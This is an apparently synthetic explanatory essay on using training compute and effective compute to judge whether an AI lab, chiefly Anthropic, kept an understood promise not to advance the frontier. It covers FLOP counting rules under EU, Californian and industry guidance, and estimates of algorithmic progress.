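# Training compute and effective compute as tests of whether an AI lab advanced the frontier

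## The promise not to advance the frontier and the case for measuring it by compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so researchers use compute to explain and forecast progress, and some legislators use it to decide which models a law covers. Effective compute also counts improvements in method. If a lab learns to reach the same result with half the operations, the same amount of training compute now gives it twice as much effective compute.

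Training compute and effective compute could also be used to test whether an AI lab has held back. Some AI developers have said, or people have understood them to say, that they would not advance the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models in existence. Whether a lab has kept to such a statement depends on what counts as advancing the frontier. Under one definition, a lab does so only if it trains a model with more compute than anyone has used before. People wanted such a definition because of a case involving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

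### What people understood Anthropic to have promised

Seven former OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), chief executive Dario Amodei described the plan as a bet on "scaling plus safety", which meant building large models and then studying how to make them safe. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a tension in this plan. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models, so the researchers need models close to the best. But building such models may also hasten the arrival of dangerous ones. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research until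 the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

That describes past conduct and a general wish, which is much weaker than a promise to stay behind. The stronger version comes from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, got the impression from Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to a participant in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 thread on the forum LessWrong. In an earlier LessWrong thread, *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern described a similar talk with Amodei in October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, but would sell access only to second-best models and wait for a competitor to move first. In *Anthropic's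 Core Views on AI Safety*, a discussion of the company's essay, a commenter passed on an employee's remark that Anthropic wanted to be near the front, but not at the very front, to avoid feeding a race.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said that the largest version, Opus, "outperforms its peers on most of the common evaluation benchmarks". Some participants in the Claude 3 thread saw this as a broken promise, or something close to one. One argued that if Opus did not outperform its peers, the announcement was misleading, and if it did, the earlier reassurances were misleading. This commenter granted that Anthropic had never, to their knowledge, publicly said it would hold back. But they pointed to a leaked pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", and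 to podcast remarks that had suggested the opposite. In one of these, Amodei said that Anthropic should not try to build models "way bigger than other orgs are building them".

Others thought there had been no promise to break. An Anthropic employee wrote in the same thread that, before joining, they never had the impression that the company would avoid advancing the state of the art. As they understood it, the strategy was to think carefully about when to release models, and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety work. On this reading, Anthropic's binding commitment is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which ties the pace of scaling to the company's own safety measures. Gwern saw no contradiction with the investor pitch, since a company can be far ahead without selling its best model. Another commenter guessed that the intention had been real until 2022 and lapsed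 when ChatGPT intensified competition. Later in 2024, a participant in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and being told it did not.

The reports of an assurance are similar enough that Anthropic's leaders probably did say something like this around 2022. But the reports are recollections of private conversations, and nobody in these threads produced a written commitment, so it is unclear how firm the assurance was.

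A signed document would have settled only part of the dispute, because the participants also disagreed about whether Claude 3 was an advance. The answer depended largely on which version of GPT-4 they compared it with. Anthropic's table mostly used the original from March 2023. OpenAI had since improved the model, and in a compilation posted in the Claude 3 thread, the November 2023 version beat Opus on every benchmark for which both had scores. Anthropic had acknowledged in a footnote that others reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4. One participant tested the models on 267 puzzles from the word game Connections, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3. Opus seemed likely to lead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Several people concluded that the release had not meaningfully advanced the frontier, and so Anthropic had not broken a promise. But when the participant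 in the later thread asked Anthropic, the company said it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art, which contradicted its defenders' argument. Another commenter there said of such commitments that "you would need clarity on how to measure the commitment".

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The same letters sometimes stand for operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed, but here they always mean a total number of operations. Developers use most of a model's operations in a few distinct stages.

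In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters. By a common estimate, this takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. A participant in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gave a figure that follows this estimate, 120N² FLOP for a model with N parameters trained on 20N tokens. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study made twenty tokens per parameter the standard ratio for dividing a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. At that ratio, a run of 10^26 FLOP corresponds to a model of about 0.9 trillion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens.

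Pretraining loss is the average error of those predictions on text held out from training. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a model that gives high probability to what comes next has a low loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) presents pretraining as the source of a modern model's intelligence, which the many other techniques mostly harness.

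Post-training is everything that developers do to the model after pretraining. Its largest part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good attempts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches models, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Post-training does not affect pretraining loss. Inference is the use of the finished model. It also uses operations every time someone asks a question, but they are not part of training compute.

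Scaling laws connect compute with loss. Anthropic credits several members of its future founding team with making the idea precise in 2019, when they showed that models improve predictably with more parameters and more data. One usual form is

L(C) = E + (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the pretraining loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, because text is partly unpredictable. C₀ is a scale constant, and α is a small positive exponent that determines how fast the loss falls. Researchers obtain E, C₀ and α by training models of different sizes and fitting the curve to the results. With an α of 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11 percent. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Amodei gave a simplified version in which each doubling of the model's size lowers the loss by another 0.1.

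Two features of the law matter for any rule about compute. Its constants depend on the training method and the kind of data, so a better method can lower C₀ and reach the same loss with less compute. The law also predicts loss, but people who worry about the frontier care about what models can do, which improves unevenly as loss falls. Amodei's example in the interview was adding two three-digit numbers. A model with five billion parameters always got it wrong, and one with a hundred billion got it right 70 or 80 percent of the time, although the loss had fallen smoothly between them.

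Pretraining loss is still falling, and it has fallen faster recently. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one break to figures OpenAI published for its own models. Log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Because the fit plots loss against release date, it cannot by itself separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

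### The largest-run rule

The proposal to define restraint by compute comes down to one sentence. A lab does not advance the frontier as long as no training run of its own exceeds the largest training run so far. In symbols, a lab that starts a run r at time t complies if

C(r) ≤ C_ref(t)

where C(r) is the total compute of the run and C_ref(t) is the compute of the reference run, the largest that any developer has completed by then. A lab may match the reference. It may not pass it.

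The largest-run rule is close in spirit to Amodei's remark about models "way bigger" than those of other organisations. It differs from the assurance that Moskovitz and Gwern described, which was about launches. Under Gwern's version, Anthropic could train the world's largest model as long as it didn't release it. The largest-run rule forbids that because it restricts training. It doesn't restrict releases, so a lab could launch the best model in the world and comply, provided the model came from a run no larger than the reference.

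The Claude 3 dispute shows why someone might still want a compute rule. Participants argued for days over the word "meaningfully". The rule replaces that word with a number, so two people with the same training records and counting method should reach the same verdict.

A lab can also calculate pretraining compute before it begins, from the planned size of the model and amount of text. It can measure benchmark scores only after it has spent the money and trained the model, and those scores can jump from one model to the next. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes Anthropic's figures for its internal test of coding tasks, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64 percent of problems, up from 38 percent for Claude 3 Opus. Commenters could not tell whether anyone at Anthropic had predicted the gain. A limit on compute can therefore stop a run before it starts, while a limit on scores can do so only if the lab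 forecasts them.

Measuring by compute also avoids relying on benchmarks. Nobody has to decide whether word puzzles or graduate science questions are the right test, or which version of a rival's model to test. A lab also can't improve its position by preparing for the test. Anthropic itself has used a related measure for safety, requiring a full round of evaluations after a fourfold rise in effective compute.

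History also gives the rule some support. Anthropic recalled that the compute used to train the largest models was growing tenfold a year in the mid-2010s. At that rate, a lab that declines to exceed the largest training run will usually fall behind the best model too, even if its methods are somewhat better than average. How far this applies today depends on how much labs' methods now differ.

The rule implies only that small enough runs do not advance the frontier, not that larger runs always do. A lab might waste a record amount of compute on a poor method, or train a small model for far longer than the Chinchilla ratio suggests because small models are cheaper to use. Such a lab would fail the test without having advanced the frontier. This error is tolerable for a voluntary promise, because it restricts the lab somewhat without making anyone else less safe. The serious error is when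 a lab passes the test but still advances the frontier.

### The argument in five premises

For compliance with the rule to show real restraint, five things have to be true.

1. Everyone can count a run's compute in one agreed way. The estimate of six operations per parameter per token covers pretraining and leaves out whatever comes after. This has already caused confusion. When Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, it took a further post on Twitter to establish that the figure included reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports.

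2. More capable models need larger runs. This premise carries most of the weight, and the scaling law supports it only for as long as the method stays the same. Anthropic's 2023 essay already named improved algorithms beside data and computation as a main ingredient of progress. A commenter in backslashN's thread notes that the 10^26 figure covers most Claude models of 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities. If the best models before them had come from larger runs, those releases are counterexamples.

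3. Training fixes what a model can do, and spending more when someone uses it makes no difference. The scores in the Claude 3 dispute already depended a little on use: Anthropic's footnote mentioned that engineers had obtained higher results from a newer GPT-4 by optimising the prompts and worked examples they gave it. If longer reasoning or many parallel attempts can lift a model much further than that, a lab could advance the frontier with no new training run at all.

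4. Outsiders know how large the largest run was and can compare rivals with it. A lab knows its own compute but has to estimate everyone else's, and Kaplan observes, of measurements of pretraining loss, that labs rarely share such data. Unreleased models make the comparison harder. The commenter in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* wondered whether the first Claude had been ahead of the public models and yet behind private ones, and had no means of finding out.

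5. The reference stays put. Under the rule as stated it does not, because C_ref rises whenever anyone completes a larger run. With the tenfold yearly growth of the mid-2010s, a lab that always stayed one step behind the leader could comply every year and still have multiplied its compute a thousandfold after three.

The first four premises yield the narrow conclusion. Suppose a lab's run is no larger than the reference run, and the lab and its observers have counted both correctly. If a more capable model would have needed a larger run, then the lab's model is no more capable than the best model the reference run could produce. If use adds no capability, this remains true after release. A broader conclusion, that compliance limits how capable the lab's models will become, also requires a fixed reference. If the reference can move, the rule governs only the order in which labs reach a given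 level of capability.

The argument also depends on how strictly one reads "need" in the second premise. If more capable models always need larger training runs, compliance proves that a lab did not advance the frontier. If they usually do, compliance is only evidence, and its strength depends on how often exceptions occur and whether the labs that would make such a promise are the most likely to produce them. They may be, because a lab with unusually good methods gives up the least by accepting a limit on compute.

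## What counts as the compute of a training run

Comparing a training run with the reference run requires a method of counting operations and a decision about which operations to include. The counting methods are fairly standard, and most of the disagreement is about where a run begins and ends.

### Counting from the model and counting from the chips

A developer that knows the size of its model and the amount of training text can apply the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token:

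C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out how that research group fills in its database of AI models, explains where the six comes from. To predict a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Researchers call this a forward pass. Learning from the error requires a backward pass through the network, which takes twice as many operations again.

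The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models because they use only a few of their many sub-networks on each token, and the rest do no arithmetic for that token.

For a hypothetical model with 450 billion active parameters trained on 27 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion, or about 7.3×10^25 FLOP. If the model used an eighth of its parameters on each token, it would have 3.6 trillion parameters in total. Using that total in the formula would give 5.8×10^26 FLOP, eight times too much.

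The other method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves. It is below 100 percent partly because chips are idle while data moves from memory or between chips. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, so 25,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation perform about 7.8×10^25 FLOP.

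The two results differ by 7 percent, which is close enough for most purposes. But an outsider who knew only the chips and the dates would have to guess the utilisation, and guesses within the typical range give estimates from 5.8×10^25 to 9.7×10^25.

### What existing rules include

Three published sources describe what a developer should count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how companies should apply the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the largest models, defines the count in one sentence. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, includes that sentence in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives its recommendations in an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute.

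The European Commission counts training compute in two ways. For most general-purpose models, it counts only the compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. For models with "systemic risk", the law's category for the most capable ones, it uses a cumulative total, which generally covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The table uses the cumulative total.

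| Does the count include... | European Commission | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
| Earlier training of a model that the developer builds on | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
| Using a model to write training text | Yes, unless the text is public | Not specified | Not specified |
| Training a "teacher" model for this one to imitate | No | Not specified | Not specified |
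| Failed experiments and discarded versions | No | Not specified | No |
| All the models that went into a merged model | Yes | Not specified | Yes, if the developer trains the result further |
| Extra weight for high-precision arithmetic | No | No | No |

The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission also both leave out recomputation. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again during the backward pass. Recomputing everything would add about one forward pass, or a third more operations, without improving the model.

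The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent, while the European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent. Under the Commission's standard, a reported 10^26 could be anything from 0.7 to 1.3×10^26. That may be precise enough for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, but it is too loose for the largest-run rule if a lab wants to train right up to the reference, because both numbers being compared could be off by that much.

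No public body measures these totals. *FLOP around and find out*, an essay on estimating the size of training runs, points out that the European and Californian thresholds depend entirely on developers' own reports. However, SB 53 requires a Californian agency to review the definition every year and consider whether outsiders could verify it.

### How the doubtful items change the total

**Reinforcement learning.** Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, co-written with Google DeepMind researchers, says that pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when European legislators drafted the AI Act. Leaving out the rest therefore made little difference. But for R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. The same ratio would raise the hypothetical model's compute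 from 7.3×10^25 to 8.7×10^25. Epoch AI also found that reinforcement learning compute had been growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. It expected that reinforcement learning could soon use more compute than pretraining.

A count that includes reinforcement learning also needs a rule for counting the compute spent on the model's attempts. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about six. A lab that counts only the learning therefore records three quarters of the total. If it learns from only one attempt in four, it records 43 percent. Many labs also train a separate reward model to score the attempts. The Commission doesn't count that training, although the quality of the scores largely determines what the main model learns.

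**Synthetic data** is training text generated by another model. Generating it requires only forward passes, so each token takes two operations per active parameter of the generating model. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters generated 5 trillion of the hypothetical model's 27 trillion training tokens. Generating them adds 10^25 FLOP. If the developer kept only one in four generated tokens, generation adds 4×10^25 FLOP instead, bringing the total to 1.13×10^26.

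The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training text, including text the developer discards. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best ten and counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those ten. Some in the industry have objected that the compute used to generate text has no direct connection to the text that ends up in a large run. The example is a fairly good reply when the developer generated the text for that run, but a weaker one when the text comes from a general stock that many projects use.

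Generating synthetic training data can take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter as much as pretraining, though Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. Models now also generate training material other than text. Kimi K2's developers used models to create practice environments for it, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and no existing rule clearly covers how to count the compute this used.

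In **distillation**, a smaller student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger teacher model gives to each possible next token. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the compute. A full count of the compute would include the student's training, the teacher's training and the forward passes in which the teacher produced the probabilities. If the hypothetical model had a teacher that took 9×10^25 FLOP to train, the two training runs together would come to 1.63×10^26 FLOP.

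The Commission excludes the compute used to train a teacher model, even when the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. This omission does limited harm under the largest-run rule, because a lab's own teacher is also a run and may not exceed the reference either. But a lab could still get around the rule by using another company's larger model as the teacher, or by training a chain of models, each teaching the next and none exceeding the reference.

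**Failed and exploratory runs.** If the lab had abandoned its first attempt at the hypothetical model 60 percent of the way through and started again, it would have used 1.17×10^26 FLOP in total but would still report 7.3×10^25. The Frontier Model Forum justifies this by saying that the final model doesn't explicitly include information from discarded branches. The Commission excludes compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans".

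This seems right for an outright failure, which leaves nothing in the finished model. Selection is harder to classify. If a lab trains five variants and releases the best, the other four affected the result much as the 90 rejected samples did in the Commission's example, yet the Forum would leave them out. The phrase about humans is also becoming dated, since AI systems now do part of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research and development is done by AI and how the company allocates its compute. Measuring compute allocation doesn't depend on where one run stops and the next begins.

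**Continued pretraining.** A lab can train a finished model on more text. If it trained the hypothetical model on another 27 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.46×10^26, though neither half exceeds 10^26. If labs could count each extension as a new run, they would never reach any limit. SB 53 prevents this by adding the compute for later modifications to that of the original run, and the Commission likewise counts the training behind any weights that a developer starts from. Continued pretraining is probably common. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's thread, infers from loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic that both companies are likely doing it.

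Public databases may count training compute differently from the law. Epoch AI includes pretrained base models in its training compute figure but records fine-tuning in a separate column, so its figure can be lower than the total calculated under the law.

**Merged models.** Developers sometimes average the parameters of several models to make a new one. If two models were trained separately with 7.3×10^25 FLOP each, the merged model counts as 1.46×10^26 FLOP. If they were instead two branches of one 7.3×10^25 FLOP base model, each with 5×10^24 FLOP of further training, the merged model counts as 8.3×10^25 FLOP, because the base model's compute is counted only once. If the lab had kept only the better branch, it would report 7.8×10^25 FLOP for almost the same work.

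The Frontier Model Forum treats a combination of models as one model only if the developer trained the parts together. A chatbot with a separately trained safety filter therefore counts as two models, and the training compute of each is counted separately.

**Low-precision arithmetic.** FP8 stores each number in 8 bits, where BF16 uses 16. Most chips run about twice as fast in FP8, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. The 25,000 H100s from the earlier example could perform about 1.6×10^26 operations in 90 days in FP8, compared with 7.8×10^25 in BF16. All three sets of rules count FP8 and BF16 operations equally, so the FP8 run counts as twice as large even though it used the same chips for the same time.

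This is defensible, since what a model learns depends mainly on the number of operations used to train it and much less on their precision. But outsiders who know the chips and not the number format can easily misestimate the compute by a factor of two. For one small medical language model, Epoch AI found that missing details of this kind could change the estimate fourfold.

### Counting the whole causal history

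One proposal for international oversight of large runs would remove most of these boundaries. It would count every computation in a run's causal history back to before September 2021, including the training of the base model, of any models that wrote training data, of the models that wrote data for those models, and so on. It would also weight operations by format, so that an FP16 operation counts as 1.2 FP8 operations and a 4-bit operation as 0.7. A developer that starts from random parameters and uses only text that provably existed before September 2021 would have no compute to add from earlier models.

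This would close the gap that distillation leaves, because a chain of small runs would add up to one large total. But it works badly when that total is compared with the largest run so far. Much recent text on the web comes from chatbots. If some of a lab's training text came from a model that the largest run produced, the lab's total includes all the compute of that run plus the lab's own, so it exceeds the largest run however small the new run is. Only a lab that trained on old text could stay below the largest run. The proposal avoids this problem because it sets its thresholds by schedule and expert vote rather than by the largest run.

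### One model under different counts

Suppose the reference run took 10^26 FLOP and a lab has promised not to exceed that. The lab pretrains the hypothetical model and later continues pretraining it on another 9 trillion tokens. One of the lab's older models, with a trillion active parameters, generated 10 trillion tokens for the continued pretraining, and the lab kept half of them. The lab then applies reinforcement learning to the new model and releases it.

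| Stage | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining | 7.3×10^25 | 7.3×10^25 |
| Continued pretraining | 2.4×10^25 | 9.7×10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5×10^25 | 1.12×10^26 |
| Writing the synthetic text | 2.0×10^25 | 1.32×10^26 |
| Training the older model that wrote it | 9.0×10^25 | 2.22×10^26 |

Whether the lab kept its promise depends on how the same training is counted. If each stage is a separate run, it did, because its largest run was the older model, at 9×10^25. Under SB 53's definition, the released model took 1.12×10^26, which is over the limit. The European Commission's cumulative count gives 1.32×10^26, and a count that also includes the older model gives more than twice the reference.

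A pledge of restraint should use a cumulative count of compute, because the lab decides where each stage ends and could otherwise comply by dividing up the work. The total should include all the training behind the released parameters, whoever carried it out, and the compute used to generate private synthetic text, including text that was discarded. It should also include the training of any of the lab's own models that served as teachers or wrote the data. The Commission can leave those models out, since it wants to identify models that need scrutiny and can examine a powerful teacher separately. But if a lab that promised not to use more compute than anyone before it left them out, it could get around the promise with a chain of small runs. The count has to exclude the compute behind public text, or nobody could comply. It can also exclude failed experiments, since they have more to do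 with how fast a lab learns than with what went into one model.

Ideally the lab would count the reference run in the same way, but it will rarely know how much reinforcement learning or synthetic data a rival used. In that case, it can count its own run broadly and include only the compute it can establish for the rival's. This may keep the lab below the true limit, but for a promise of this kind that is safer than exceeding it.

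## How better algorithms raise capability without a larger run

Better algorithms are the most direct reason to doubt the second premise, that more capable models need larger runs. Researchers have tried for several years to measure how fast algorithms improve, and in December 2026 Anthropic gave some evidence from its own models.

### The compute multiplier

A compute multiplier is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach a given result. If one method needs 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain score and a newer one needs 2.5×10^25, the newer method has a multiplier of 4. "Method" here means everything about training except the amount of compute, such as the design of the network, the choice of text and the procedure for adjusting the parameters. A run's effective compute is its training compute times the multiplier.

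A single multiplier can be misleading, because some methods help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C), defined so that the new method with C/f(C) operations performs as well as the old method with C operations.

The scaling law L(C) = E + (C₀ / C)^α shows when f is constant. A method that only lowers C₀ has the same multiplier at every scale. A method that raises the exponent from α to β, and leaves E unchanged, has a multiplier that grows with the run:

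f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

If α were 0.05 and β were 0.06, each tenfold increase in compute would raise the multiplier by about 47 percent. Such a method could look hardly worth adopting in a small experiment but help a great deal in a full-sized run.

### Where the gains come from

To find out which improvements mattered, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes saved little compute. Different schedules for shrinking the parameter updates during training made almost no difference. Better optimizers (the rules that turn a model's errors into parameter updates) and better normalization, which keeps the network's internal values in a workable range, helped more, but each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

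The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted total of 21.7 times over an older type of network, but the models that combined the improvements achieved 7.9 times. Anyone who estimates a lab's advantage by combining published figures for individual improvements will probably overestimate it.

The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer. LSTMs, which many language models used before 2017, read a text one token at a time and carry forward a compressed memory of it. The Transformer can relate each token directly to all the earlier ones. In the experiments, its multiplier over the LSTM was 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating the same curves to the size of runs in 2017 gives a multiplier of about 77.

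The balance between model size and the amount of training text also matters more at scale. A 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more text. The Chinchilla study found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. These recommendations give similar results at the scales Kaplan's team tested but diverge in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction was worth a 3.7-fold gain in effective compute by 2023. That figure assumes developers had been following the earlier advice, which is unknown for many models.

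They relied on earlier research for other sources of efficiency. They credited mixture-of-experts designs with a factor of two. Better selection of training text may add a factor of up to three, and better ways of dividing text into tokens a factor of about 1.7, but they considered these two figures too uncertain to include in their total.

That total is a 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM by 2023. The move to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. But the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated to models thousands of times larger. The experiments support the claim that gains depend on scale better than they support any estimate of the gains at today's scale.

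### How fast efficiency improves

Estimates of the yearly rate differ widely, partly because researchers have measured different things. The usual starting point is a 2024 study that Ho describes in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, according to EA Crux Project's *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*. The study found that the compute required to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the required compute falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 across the confidence interval.

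Over those eleven years, the gains compounded to a factor of about 22,000. Raw compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over a similar period, so Ho concluded that algorithms had mattered less than scale. A known weakness of the method is that labs improved their algorithms and enlarged their runs at the same time, which makes it hard to tell from historical results which was responsible. Gundlach and colleagues cite one reanalysis suggesting that correcting for this might cut the estimated gain by a factor of ten.

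Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid the problem. They first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, so that a model is expected to score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. (The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses the same approach.) Then they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

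where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the method. Meta had trained each of three families of Llama models at several sizes with one recipe. Within a family only compute varies, so the slope gives k without any interference from better methods. It averaged 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

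The uncertainty is very large, with values of k from the three families implying anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold, while the two older families give fourfold and fivefold. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result least. Their model also assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

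The sixfold figure is also hard to apply to training because the models that set records after September 2024 were all reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought before answering. Part of what looks like a better training method may therefore be extra compute used when the model answers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It uses the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, which often come from labs catching up with a leader. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months on less training compute. A follower knows that the result is possible and may be able to learn from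 the leader's outputs, so its compute savings probably overstate what a lab can achieve when it is first.

At the other end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates the rate at about 1.6-fold a year with the amount of data and model size held fixed. This estimate excludes any gains from choosing a better model size or a better balance between model size and data.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | After two years |
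|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training with data and model size fixed | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Ho | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models at the frontier of capability | 6 | 36 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best methods, whatever their capability | 9 | 81 |
| MIRI | Cheapest models to reach a given level, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 256–3,600 |

Two other estimates fall near the lower middle of this range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year, and a threefold estimate that other researchers derived from the falling prices of open models. For a lab at or near the frontier, a rate between threefold and sixfold a year seems most plausible up to 2025, though it may have risen since.

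### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the article containing the company's pretraining losses. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, posted about training compute the same day. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026, in Chinese) covers both in detail.

McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some frontier models, used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less. That figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not stay below it by shifting compute to a later stage of training.

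Kaplan's explanation was that algorithmic progress had been so rapid in the past few years that it now dominated capability growth, and a run's total compute had become a poor guide to what the model could do. This is the reverse of the finding for the decade before 2023. It also goes further than the estimate by Ho and colleagues, who attributed a little over half of the frontier's annual gain to better methods, or about 0.3 of 0.55 units of capability.

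He also predicted that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. If he is right, a lab could obey a fixed limit on the size of its largest run without holding back its research.

The disclosure does not specify which models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. Nesov, in backslashN's thread, points out that "most" is compatible with larger runs for Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. He thinks the models below the line include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. He had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he cut his estimate of the hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000.

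If Nesov is right, Anthropic's best models still came from its largest runs, and the second premise holds as a tendency. Anthropic has not published the figures that would show whether any leading Claude model outperformed an earlier model that had a larger training run.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 may be an example of better algorithms raising capability without a larger run. On the company's internal version of the capabilities index, Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 in August 2026 and Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 in September, according to 机器之心. Yet Opus 5.5 is built on a smaller pretrained model than Fable 5.2. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training, and if so, Fable 5.1 would be just as large. This evidence is only suggestive, because a smaller model can take as much compute as a larger one if the lab trains it for longer.

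Anthropic did not say which new algorithms each model used or how much each one contributed, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 notes in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Nesov infers from the published losses that methods that became available in 2026 have a combined multiplier of about 3. If Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP, which is also a guess, Anthropic could now train a model of the same quality with 10^26 FLOP. A model that would have required exceeding a 10^26 FLOP limit in the spring could then be trained within that limit by the end of the year.

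### The same run two years later

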